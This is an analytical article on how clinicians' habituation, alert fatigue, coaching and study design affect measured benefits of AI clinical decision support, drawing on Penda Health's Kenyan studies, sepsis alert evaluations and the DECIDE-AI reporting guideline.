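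Korom and colleagues describe the effect as significantly greater after the first month. A rough calculation from their intervals supports this for history-taking. For treatment errors, chance alone would produce a change at least this large about 7% of the time. For tests, the reduction was slightly smaller in the main period.

### Practice, coaching and repairs

Even if the improvement was real, the officers' growing experience may not have caused it, because Penda was also repairing the software and coaching the officers.

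During the first month, Penda adjusted the prompts and made the system faster, because feedback had been arriving too late. Officers gave a thumbs down to about 13% of the responses they rated in the first two weeks and 4% to 7% in later weeks.

Penda began the coaching because, in the first month, officers with AI left only slightly fewer visits in red than officers without it, even though the warnings were generally good. From March, respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached officers individually. Managers told each officer with AI her left-in-red rate and how it compared with her peers', and publicly recognised those who used the tool well. Coaches also asked officers to type their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had collected the medicine.

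| | With AI, start | With AI, end | Without AI, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in which a first check was red | 45% | 35% | 45–50% |
| Visits left in red | 35–40% | 20% | About 40% |

The left-in-red rate fell partly because officers triggered fewer first warnings. Without AI, the number of visits that ended in red was about 84% of the number that started in red. At that ratio, the drop in first warnings alone would have lowered the AI group's left-in-red rate only to about 29%. Officers therefore produced roughly half of the final 20-point gap between the groups by avoiding warnings and the other half by resolving them.

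Korom and colleagues think first warnings fell because officers learned from the tool and improved their practice. But the officers knew the software would check their notes and that managers were judging them by its warnings, so they may partly have learned what to write to avoid a red warning. Penda could test this by switching them to shadow mode for a few weeks. If they have become better clinicians, first warnings should stay near 35% even when nobody sees them.

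A low left-in-red rate is not always good either. The physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the diagnosis was left in red and 21% of those where it was left in green. The warnings were therefore informative, but more than half of the diagnoses left in red contained no error that the physicians considered important. By the end, the tenth of officers with the lowest rates left no visits in red. They may have been dealing with every real problem, or they may have been editing their notes until the warning disappeared, which would be automation bias.

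The officers with the highest left-in-red rates got worse towards the end of the coaching period. Korom and colleagues suspect that these officers had generally disengaged.

In the main period, the officers with AI also received coaching, while the other group had neither. Feedback on performance might reduce errors without any AI. Shadow mode recorded left-in-red rates for both groups, so Penda could have given the other group the same feedback without showing them the warnings. The remaining difference between the groups would have been a better estimate of what the warnings added.

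### The randomised trial

PATH (2025), the global health nonprofit that sponsored the trial, announced it on 11 March, while the coaching was still under way. The trial started on 22 April, four days after Korom's study ended, and recruited patients until 16 July. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

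The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI and 51 without it, and analysed data from 9,347 patients. The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). The odds ratio, adjusted for clinic and officer, was 0.77 in favour of AI (0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not establish a benefit.

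There were slightly more treatment failures with AI in the raw figures, but after adjustment the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The results probably differ because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without AI and 90 saw one with it, while at Zimmerman the numbers were 401 and 1,088. If failures were more common at clinics where more patients saw an officer with AI, the raw comparison would make AI look worse than it was. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure is the adjusted reduction in the odds.

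The trial did find better notes and decisions with AI. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high with AI for the diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34).

Officers still did not follow much of the advice. The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. In 72% of cases, the physicians considered the officer's decision about how far to follow the alert unjustified.

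### Comparing the two results

The trial does not contradict the earlier study, because the two had different main outcomes. The earlier study's reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors both convert to odds ratios of about 1.3 in favour of AI. The trial's odds ratios for similar ratings are higher, at about 1.7, but their confidence intervals include 1.3. The studies also used different scales and reviewers, so the higher estimates do not show that the effect grew.

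In Korom's study, 3.8% of patients treated with AI and 4.3% of those treated without it said in a follow-up call that they were not feeling better. This difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial was far too small to detect the benefit that the earlier study suggests. Its planners aimed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. But if AI prevents 13% of treatment errors, it is unlikely to prevent half of all treatment failures, many of which have other causes. If failures also fell by 13%, a trial with the same assumptions about clustering would need roughly 130,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000.

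The trial also tested the tool with less support, as Agweyu and colleagues introduced no extra incentives or enforcement to make officers use it. In Korom's study, visits took longer with AI (a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 without it), but in the trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Officers may have become quicker at handling the alerts or spent less effort on them.

The trial began in the same clinics only days after the rollout, so many officers must already have been experienced with the AI. During the rollout, the median officer with AI used it in 395 of the visits studied. But Agweyu and colleagues do not report a run-in period or how many officers in each group had used the second version before.

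How to interpret the result depends on whether the trial team assigned officers afresh. If it did, about half of each group would have come straight from 11 weeks with AI. Some officers in the comparison group would have brought habits learned from it, which could make the benefit look smaller, and about half of the AI group would still have been getting used to it. If officers instead mostly stayed in their earlier groups, the trial compared experienced users with officers who had never used the second version.

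### Counting the settling-in period

Korom's study could have reported a different headline reduction in treatment errors depending on the period it used. The reduction was 4.3% in the first month, 12.7% afterwards, and about 9% across both periods, weighted by their number of visits.

The 12.7% figure is most relevant to a clinic that plans to use the repaired software for years and to coach its staff. A clinic that installs the software without coaching might get a result closer to the first month's. Leaving out the first month removes early faults that Penda has since fixed, but also the only evidence of how officers responded to the tool without active coaching.

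Patients are also at risk while clinicians get used to the tool. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit to an officer in the AI group. The software had produced several red alerts recommending that the officer recheck the child's breathing and give oxygen. It is unclear whether the officer saw them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably. The AI did not cause this death, but an evaluation of how to introduce such a tool has to count failures like this one. Clinics with high staff turnover will always have some officers who are still getting used to the tool.

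Including the first month, however, makes the result depend heavily on how long the study lasts. If the 12.7% reduction had continued for a year after the first month, the overall figure would have been about 12%, so leaving out the first month would hardly have mattered. In an 11-week study, leaving it out changes the result by more than a third.

Trialists should therefore report both periods, and treat the combined result as the main one when they want to know what happens if a clinic adopts the tool. They need to set the length of the settling-in period in advance, or they could be tempted to exclude whichever weeks look worst. As with a run-in, the later period may not show an AI tool at its best. Korom and colleagues followed officers for only seven weeks after the first month, with coaching still active. That was too short to show whether officers would keep responding to the warnings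 once the coaching stopped.

Reporting two periods would still not show whether practice, coaching or better software caused the change. Penda could have finished fixing the software first, then started coaching randomly chosen groups of officers at different times. A jump in each group when its coaching began would suggest that coaching caused the change, while a gradual change as officers handled more cases would suggest practice.

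Researchers could also learn more from the existing trial, whose data Agweyu and colleagues plan to deposit within 12 months of publication. If Penda's logs record how long each officer had already used the tool, researchers could compare new and experienced users. The trial had too few treatment failures for a useful comparison, but they might learn from the 2,000 rated visits and 1,000 reviewed alerts whether officers made better decisions with practice or merely accepted more of the AI's advice.

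## Electronic alerts that clinicians stop answering

In the Kenyan clinics, officers resolved more of the software's red warnings as the weeks passed, while coaches and managers encouraged them to do so. Elsewhere, clinicians dismiss a large share of alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which override rates ranged from 49% to 96%.

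To detect alert fatigue, researchers have to follow clinicians' responses over time. A high override rate alone does not prove fatigue, because the alerts may be poor and clinicians may have ignored them from the first day.

### One alert over 36 weeks

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, did this with a simple alert that prompted physicians to refer patients to an ongoing clinical trial. They followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks. The physicians responded to about 50% of alerts at first and 35% at the end, according to Health Data Management. The rate fell by 2.7% of its current value every two weeks, a pace at which it would take about a year to halve. (Ancker and colleagues describe this as a weekly fall, but that would have brought the rate below 20% by the end.)

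Referrals fell much faster, from about 33% to 9%, and the share of responses that led to a referral fell from roughly two-thirds to a quarter. Physicians may have run out of suitable patients, having already referred or ruled out most of the people who triggered the alert. If they had only stopped noticing the alert, responses and referrals should have fallen at about the same pace.

They may also have learned that few referrals led to an enrolment. *Effect of a clinical trial alert system on physician participation* describes an earlier alert of the same kind, after which referrals rose from 5.7 to 59.5 a month but enrolments only from 2.9 to 6.0. About half of referrals led to an enrolment before the alert and about a tenth afterwards, so physicians who noticed the drop had good reason to refer more selectively.

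Embi and Leonard could have separated exposure from these other causes by waiting until week 30 to switch the alert on for some physicians. If those physicians had then responded to half of their alerts while the others responded to about a third, exposure would have been the likely cause.

### Seen too often, or too many at once

Ancker and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms behind alert fatigue. In *desensitisation*, a clinician responds less to an alert because she has seen the same one many times. In *overload*, she gets so much information that she cannot pick out what matters. A hospital could treat desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look, but to treat overload it would need to send fewer alerts or simplify clinicians' work.

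The researchers tested both ideas using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. In a year, a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 1,000 drug warnings. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders and less than 1% of the drug warnings.

Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. A clinician who accepts 20% would drop to 14% with one more reminder per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so general busyness does not seem to explain the lower acceptance.

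Ancker and colleagues looked for desensitisation by following six newly launched reminders. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed an early peak followed by a fall, and patients who came later in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

These results favour overload, but less firmly than they first appear to. If an ignored reminder returns at the next visit, clinicians who ignore reminders will receive more of them, and more repeats, so low acceptance would cause the high volume. When a clinician had overridden a reminder once, she overrode later repeats for that patient 88% of the time, compared with 52% if she had accepted it. She may often have had a good reason for the first override that still applied.

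The test for desensitisation was also weak. The estimated monthly trends for the six reminders ranged from a rise of roughly 17% to a fall of roughly 29%. Estimates this scattered could easily hide a decline like the one Embi and Leonard found, which was about 6% a month. The clinicians had also been using the same record system for years, so they may already have been tired of reminders when the new ones appeared.

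The decline Embi and Leonard found fits desensitisation better than overload, because physicians kept seeing the same alert. But overload can also grow over time, since a hospital may add other alerts. Murad (2021), in *Decline in Physicians' Response to a Non-Interruptive Clinical Decision Support Alert*, notes that little is known about how competing alerts affect the response to an existing one.

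Researchers also rarely say what would count as fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. The paper recommends measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in *appropriate* responses from an established baseline. By that standard, a doctor who learns to dismiss only false alarms is not fatigued, even if her override rate doubles.

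### Why most alerts can be false

Even a fairly accurate alert is usually wrong when the condition is rare. *Sepsis*, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a common target for AI alerts because early antibiotics save lives. Suppose 2% of hospital patients have sepsis, and an alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 patients:

- 20 have sepsis, and the alert flags 16 of them.
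- 980 do not have sepsis, and the alert flags 98 of them.

Only 16 of the 114 alerts, about one in seven, are true. The table shows how this share changes with prevalence and specificity when sensitivity stays at 80%.

| Patients with sepsis | Specificity | True alerts per 1,000 patients | False alerts per 1,000 patients | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 4 | About 100 | 4% |
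| 2% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 2% | 95% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 10% | 90% | 80 | 90 | 47% |

Doctors could therefore pay attention to alerts in an emergency department where one patient in ten has sepsis, but come to ignore alerts from the same software on a ward where one in 200 does.

A doctor learns from experience what share of alerts are true. When one alert in seven is true, she has about a 22% chance of getting ten false alarms in a row. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of neglect, each false alarm makes her less likely to follow the next alert, which can also bias a trial's result.

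Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may respond to alerts about as often as the alerts turn out to be useful, a habit psychologists call *probability matching*. If a doctor answered one alert in seven at random, she would respond to the alerts for only two or three of the 16 patients with sepsis. Matching does less harm if she can tell from the patient's condition which alerts are worth answering.

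Some sepsis alerts do worse than the example. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, describes a test of a widely used commercial model in 38,455 hospital stays. The model's sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%, and only 12% of its alerts were true. Those figures imply that about 7% of the patients had sepsis. If 2% had sepsis, about one alert in 26 would be true.

Even a correct alert can be useless if it comes too late. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, supplied by a large maker of electronic health records, appeared to identify high-risk patients 87% of the time. The figure fell to 53% when the model used only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Doctors who ignored a late alert may often have been treating the patient already.

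### A sepsis alert with a high response rate

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine-learning sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) analysed two years of TREWS use at five hospitals. TREWS shows an icon in the patient list instead of a pop-up. The clinician can open it and record whether she thinks the patient has sepsis.

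TREWS flagged 82% of the 9,805 patients who, in retrospect, had sepsis. Clinicians evaluated 73% of all alerts within three hours and 89% eventually, and they confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. About 2% of patients had sepsis, as in the worked example. Roughly one in four flagged patients had it, compared with one in seven in the example, because TREWS had a higher specificity, about 95%.

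Clinicians who had recently evaluated an alert were 22% more likely to evaluate the next one within three hours. This does not rule out desensitisation, because clinicians who like the tool will keep answering it and those who dislike it will keep ignoring it, which could produce this pattern even if nobody's habits change. Comparing each clinician's early alerts with her own later ones would remove these lasting differences.

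The clinicians also had little chance to tire of TREWS. The 1,965 who used it evaluated only about 14 flagged patients each, far fewer than the thousands of reminders a year in New York. Still, clinicians were less likely to respond promptly when their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which suggests some overload.

### Why prompt responses may not explain better outcomes

When a clinician confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than for other patients with sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that prompt confirmation was also associated with a mortality rate 3.3 percentage points lower (1.7 to 5.1) among 6,877 patients.

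But the patients whose alerts clinicians confirm are often those who most clearly have sepsis. Suppose 100 patients with obvious sepsis get antibiotics after one hour and 100 with subtle sepsis get them after four, whether or not anyone confirms the alert. If doctors promptly confirm 90 of the obvious cases and 40 of the subtle ones, the confirmed patients will wait 1.9 hours on average and the others 3.6. Prompt confirmation would appear to save more than an hour and a half, even though it had no effect on when patients were treated.

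Henry and colleagues adjusted for patients' symptoms and severity, but records do not capture everything a doctor notices at the bedside. In their study, clinicians dismissed more alerts when key symptoms were missing. Counting every prompt evaluation, including those in which the clinician rejected the alert, shrinks the difference from 1.85 hours to 1.12. Part of the larger figure therefore probably reflects the clinician's belief that the patient had sepsis. Some doctors may have decided on antibiotics first and confirmed the alert afterwards as a formality.

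Researchers can more easily randomise whether a doctor sees an alert than whether she responds to it. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand that compared a machine-learning alert with usual care. Among patients with sepsis, 68% received antibiotics within an hour of arriving with the alert, and about 60% did without it. This is better evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, though it comes from one hospital and a different system.

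### Response rates that cannot be compared

The University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many, according to EHRIntelligence. At another health system, the model produced more than 140,000 alerts in the first ten months of 2023, and staff acknowledged 13% of them, according to the *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* by AgileMD, which sells a rival tool.

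Mirugwe contrasts this 13% with TREWS and gives much of the credit to the nurses and doctors who helped design TREWS. They may well have helped, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 89% for TREWS is a share of flagged patients and the 13% is a share of alerts. If the Epic model sent eight alerts for each patient and staff acknowledged one, they would acknowledge about 13% of alerts while checking on every patient.

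The response rate per alert can fall even when clinicians respond just as often for each patient. In *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support*, a redesigned alert at another institution fired 4.92 times per patient, up from 1.12 before the redesign. Clinicians followed its link 0.67 times per patient both before and after, so their response rate per alert fell from 60% to 14%.

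The 13% also comes from a single period, so it cannot show whether staff used to respond more. More encouragingly, *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) reports that clinicians accepted 56.55% of the warnings from MedGuard, a machine-learning system that flagged 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions. Some did so by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which is easier than changing a drug. The 56.55% is an average, so it also cannot show whether clinicians accepted fewer warnings by the end.

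Even when researchers have monthly figures, clinicians' responses may have settled before the figures begin. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) followed a hospital's alerts for six months in 2023. Of the 1,500 alerts that interrupted clinicians, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Clinicians overrode eight of these 11 about 95% of the time, with no clear trend. The rate could be this high because responses had declined over a long period before anyone recorded them, or because the alerts were useless from the start.

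### Fewer alerts, tiers and muting

The most obvious remedy is to remove alerts that clinicians nearly always override. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. The rate could have fallen this much even if the pharmacists were just as fatigued and responded to the remaining alerts as before. If they accept seven of every 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will accept the same seven out of the remaining 50, and their override rate will be 86%.

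*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a larger cut. The system at an academic medical centre was producing 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, and acceptance improved. If the redesign kept the roughly four important alerts per admission, their share of all alerts rose from one in 12 to one in three, so acceptance should have improved even if clinicians were just as fatigued as before.

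Removing useless alerts saves clinicians time. To find out whether it also restores their attention, researchers should compare how clinicians respond to the remaining alerts with how they responded to those same alerts before the others were removed.

Before-and-after rates also don't show whether an improvement lasts. Suppose clinicians accept 7% of important alerts, and reducing the total number of alerts raises this to 14%. If acceptance then falls as quickly as responses did in Embi and Leonard's study, it will be back at 7% in about a year. A hospital that measured acceptance only in the first two months would see the improvement but miss most of the decline.

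A *tiered* system interrupts clinicians only for the most serious problems and displays the rest less prominently. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that single-site studies have shown that tiering is feasible, and so is software that learns which alerts each prescriber ignores and hides them. Hiding alerts is risky because a doctor who wrongly ignores warnings about kidney function would stop getting them. Clinicians may also fail to act on tiered alerts. In the Kenyan trial, officers fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts, although physicians judged nearly all of them appropriate.

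Hospitals can also hold back alerts when they are least useful. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a three-month pilot in an intensive care unit in Bern, in which an AI model warned of circulatory and respiratory failure. Clinicians complained of frequent alarms immediately after admission, so the team stopped sending alerts during each patient's first hour. Staff probably lose little by waiting, since they are likely to be watching a new patient closely anyway.

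Many hospitals let staff mute an alert for a set time, which can do much more damage. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) modelled this for a newer version of the Epic model. With muting, the model's *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a patient with sepsis at higher risk than one without, fell to 0.53, barely better than a coin toss. Patients who eventually developed sepsis had often triggered false alarms earlier in their stay, and muting one of those could also silence a later, correct alert.

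## Why an early estimate can differ from a later trial's result

Alert fatigue shrinks a tool's benefit because clinicians stop responding. When clinicians respond more, the benefit can grow or shrink, depending on how accurate the tool is and how well they spot its mistakes. This effect is easiest to calculate for a yes-or-no diagnosis.

### What different habits are worth

Suppose a clinician working alone is right in 80% of cases and an AI is right in 90%. Their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to fail on the cases the clinician gets wrong. In 100 cases, on average:

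- Both are right in 72.
- Only the AI is right in 18.
- Only the clinician is right in 8.
- Both are wrong in 2.

When both are right or both are wrong, they have given the same answer, so the AI's advice matters only in the other 26 cases. Let *a* be the chance that the clinician adopts the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and *b* the chance that she adopts it when only the AI is wrong. Then:

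accuracy with AI = 0.80 + 0.18a − 0.08b

The table applies this formula to four kinds of user. The last column repeats the calculation for a new hospital where the same AI is right in only 75% of cases. In 15 of every 100 cases there, only the AI is right, and in 20, only the clinician is right, so the formula becomes 0.80 + 0.15a − 0.20b.

| User | a | b | Change in accuracy, AI right in 90% (points) | Change in accuracy, AI right in 75% (points) |
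|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.3 | 0.1 | +4.6 | +2.5 |
| Calibrated | 0.8 | 0.2 | +12.8 | +8.0 |
| Fully deferring | 1 | 1 | +10.0 | −5.0 |
| Neglectful | 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.5 | −0.25 |

At the first hospital, the deferring clinician does more than twice as well as the sceptical one, so she has little reason to change. If she keeps deferring at the second hospital, she makes five more mistakes per 100 cases than she would with no AI. A new scanner or a change in the patients could cause a similar problem at the first hospital by making the AI less accurate there. Vasey and colleagues warn that even small differences between an AI's training data and the data it receives in the clinic, known as *dataset shift*, can significantly change its performance.

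Deferring to the AI is safe at the first hospital because the AI could correct the clinician more than twice as often as it could mislead her. She would benefit from the AI there even if she accepted wrong advice twice as readily as right advice. At the second hospital, she benefits only if she accepts right advice at least a third more readily than wrong advice.

The calibrated clinician still gains at the second hospital, but only if her judgement transfers. She may have learned which findings the AI gets wrong at the first hospital, and the AI may make different mistakes at the second. If *b* rose from 0.2 to 0.6, her entire benefit would disappear.

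The assumption of independent errors also favours the calibrated user. If the AI and the clinician tended to struggle with the same cases, and both were wrong in 5 cases out of 100 instead of 2, she would gain 11.0 points at the first hospital rather than 12.8. The deferring user would still gain 10 points, because her accuracy is the same as the AI's.

### What a short study averages

A study measures the average benefit over the cases it includes, so a short study mostly reflects clinicians' early habits. Suppose every clinician starts sceptical, then shifts towards one of the other three habits at the pace used earlier, completing 42% of the shift by her 28th case and 86% by her 100th. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, that studies of different lengths would measure.

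| Eventual habit | First 28 cases | First 100 cases | First 1,000 cases | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | +6.5 | +9.2 | +12.4 | +12.8 |
| Fully deferring | +5.8 | +7.7 | +9.7 | +10.0 |
| Neglectful | +3.7 | +2.3 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Fully deferring, AI right in 75% | +0.8 | −1.7 | −4.6 | −5.0 |

After 28 cases, better judgement and deference look almost the same. In the last row, the short study finds a slight benefit and the long one finds clear harm, although both measurements are accurate.

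The number of cases per clinician matters here, not the number of patients. A trial with 14,000 patients and 500 clinicians has only 28 cases per clinician, so its result belongs in the first column. With 14 clinicians, it would have 1,000 cases per clinician and belong in the third column. Recruiting more clinicians makes an estimate more precise but no closer to the effect after long-term use.

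The length of follow-up can mislead for the same reason. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials with follow-up of two weeks to 12 months, but researchers can follow a patient for a year after a doctor has used an AI once. The period of active use is more informative. In the review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, it was about two months in one experimental study and about nine months in another. Readers also need to know how many cases each clinician handled.

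### Gaps that practice does not explain

Habituation is only one possible reason why a later trial finds less benefit than an early study. The mixed colonoscopy results and the disappointing record of early mammography software both have several competing explanations.

To check whether habituation explains the gap, researchers can first look at new users' earliest cases in the later trial. If it does, the benefit in these cases should be about the same as in the early study, and should then change as the users gain experience. If the benefit is already smaller in those earliest cases, something else differs between the studies.

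The early estimate may come from *volunteer users*. Clinicians who offer to test a tool probably like the idea of it, and Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians' prior attitudes towards AI predict how often they accept its advice. Suppose volunteers have an *a* of 0.6 and a *b* of 0.4, which gives them a gain of 7.6 points at the first hospital. If a later trial also includes an equal number of neglectful colleagues, the average gain drops to about 4 points, even though no clinician's reliance has changed. Researchers could detect this by surveying all clinicians' attitudes before the tool arrives. If volunteering explains the difference, those with favourable attitudes should still gain about 7.6 points in the later trial.

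Volunteers may also differ in skill. Jackson and colleagues report that experts may benefit less from AI than non-experts, although the findings are mixed. The formula suggests this could happen even if experts used the advice equally well. For a clinician who is right in 90% of cases without AI, calibrated use of the same AI adds only 5.4 points, and full deference adds nothing. An early study of trainees could therefore find a much larger benefit than a later trial of senior doctors.

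*Support from developers* can also make an early study's results look better. Engineers may train the users in person and fix faults within hours, which they cannot do for hundreds of hospitals. Penda's coaching in Kenya was similar, though the clinics' own staff provided it. To detect the effect of support, researchers could record how much each site receives and end it on different dates at randomly chosen sites. If support matters, performance should drop when it ends, among both new and experienced users. A change caused by habituation would depend on how many cases each clinician had handled.

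*Being observed* may make clinicians more careful. If this affects both groups equally, the trial can understate the AI's benefit, because careful clinicians leave fewer errors for the AI to correct. The trial exaggerates the benefit when only the clinicians with AI feel watched. To make both groups feel equally watched, researchers could give the comparison group a sham AI, such as a similar-looking screen that only summarises the patient's record. This would be safer than showing false advice, but clinicians might soon guess which version they had. Researchers could also use routine logs to check whether behaviour changes when the observers leave.

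Researchers often deliberately *update the tool* between an early study and a later trial. Vasey and colleagues consider it reasonable to keep improving an AI system during early evaluation if researchers do so safely and report the changes. A definitive trial would then test a fixed version. To find out whether the updates explain a difference in results, researchers could run both versions on the same stored cases and compare the answers.

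They can do this only if they know which versions the studies used. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials and found that only 20% stated the version. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 reports, nearly all about language models, and found full details of the version in 23%. This standard was demanding because it included whether the version had changed during the trial and why.

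*Different patients* can change the benefit even if the AI and its users stay the same. Suppose AI adds 10 percentage points to clinicians' accuracy on hard cases and 2 on easy ones. An early study in which half the cases are hard will find a gain of 6 points, and a later trial in which a fifth are hard will find 3.6. Researchers can check whether case mix explains the difference by recalculating the early result with the later trial's mix. They should also compare the AI's own accuracy in the two studies, because it may be less accurate on the new patients.

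Two trials of AI stethoscopes, both included in the review *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026), show how hard such comparisons can be. In a 2024 Nigerian trial of 1,195 women, the stethoscope roughly doubled the odds of identifying a form of pregnancy-related heart weakness (odds ratio 2.12, 1.05 to 4.27). In a 2026 British trial, practices that received training and AI stethoscopes did not record more new diagnoses of heart failure (rate ratio 0.94, 0.86 to 1.02).

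The trials studied different patients and conditions, so their results don't show that the benefit faded when the technology reached routine care. The British trial covered 1.55 million people, presumably including many whom nobody examined with the device, so even a large benefit for those who were examined might not show up in the overall result.

Finally, the early result may have been high by chance. Suppose 20 hospitals test a tool that truly raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, each using 50 cases with AI and 50 without. This is a realistic size, since the median trial in Ko and colleagues' review had 100 participants. About five hospitals would see a gain of at least 10 points, and those gains would average about 14 points. If only those five hospitals then ran larger trials, the average gain would appear to fall from 14 points to 4.

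This kind of luck is hard to detect from a single pair of studies. Researchers can guard against it by registering every pilot study, so that the 15 less impressive results remain visible. They can also repeat a promising pilot with new users and new cases, which should reproduce a real benefit but probably not a lucky one.

### The size of effects in current trials

Early and late studies also often measure different outcomes. Suppose one wrong diagnosis in ten harms the patient. An AI that raises accuracy from 80% to 90% would then reduce harm from 2% of patients to 1%. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial needs about 200 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in accuracy, but about 2,300 per group to have the same chance of detecting the change in harm. These figures don't yet allow for similarities among each clinician's patients, which would raise them.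 A small study could therefore find that the AI improves diagnosis, and a larger trial could find no clear benefit to patients, even if the tool's effect was the same in both.

Recent reviews show this difference between decisions and outcomes. Ong and colleagues, who last searched the literature in April 2026, found 31 randomised trials of AI in cardiovascular care. In 22 of them (71%), AI significantly improved the main outcome, but that outcome was mostly an intermediate measure, such as the time needed to assess a scan. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviews ten trials, half of which tested AI. Eight trials reported an improvement in at least one measure of the care process, but only two reported lower mortality.

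Some effects on patients are substantial. Ong and colleagues pooled trials of decision support based on medical images and found that the risk of major cardiovascular events was 26% lower with AI (risk ratio 0.74, 0.58 to 0.96). For patients with a 10% risk under usual care, the risk would fall to 7.4% (plausible range 5.8% to 9.6%). AI analysis of heart tracings had no clear effect on the detection of heart failure (1.22, 0.70 to 2.14).

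Ong and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence behind these figures as low or very low, and judged only seven of the 31 trials to be at low risk of bias. They also had too few studies for each outcome to test whether unfavourable results had gone unpublished.

Counting successful trials can also mislead. The British stethoscope trial had 92% of the patients in the review and found no significant effect, yet it counts as one trial out of 31. Ceccarelli and colleagues classified 40 of 54 trials (74%) as positive, a similar share, but the 54 included trials of chatbots that coach patients directly. Results for tools that predict risk or advise on decisions were more mixed, and depended on how well the tools fitted into clinicians' work.

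### What early studies should report

Later readers can identify the cause of a gap only if the early study recorded enough about its users and software. DECIDE-AI, the guideline that Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, covers much of what they need. It has 17 items specific to AI, some of them in several parts, and 10 general ones. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, reproduce the full checklist. The most relevant items are:

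| Item | What researchers should report | Possible cause of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3b, 9b | How they recruited users, and the users' characteristics | Volunteers |
| 3c | Training and other steps to familiarise users with the AI | Support |
| 10a | Users' exposure to the AI, how often they used it, and whether they used it as intended | Practice |
| 11 | Changes to the AI, with their timing, reasons and any later change in outcomes | Updates |
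| 12 | Users' agreement with the AI | Changing reliance |
| 14b | Users' learning curves | Practice |

Item 12 begins, "Report on the user agreement with the AI system." Researchers should also describe when and why users departed from its recommendations and, where applicable, when the AI changed their minds. This is more useful than an agreement rate, because a changed mind is direct evidence of reliance. But researchers do not have to report whether each change was for the better. A clinician who changes her mind in 20 of 200 cases gains 8 percentage points of accuracy if 18 of the changes are correct, and nothing if only 10 are. To estimate *a* and *b*, researchers would also have to count the cases in which clinicians disagreed with the AI and kept their own answers.

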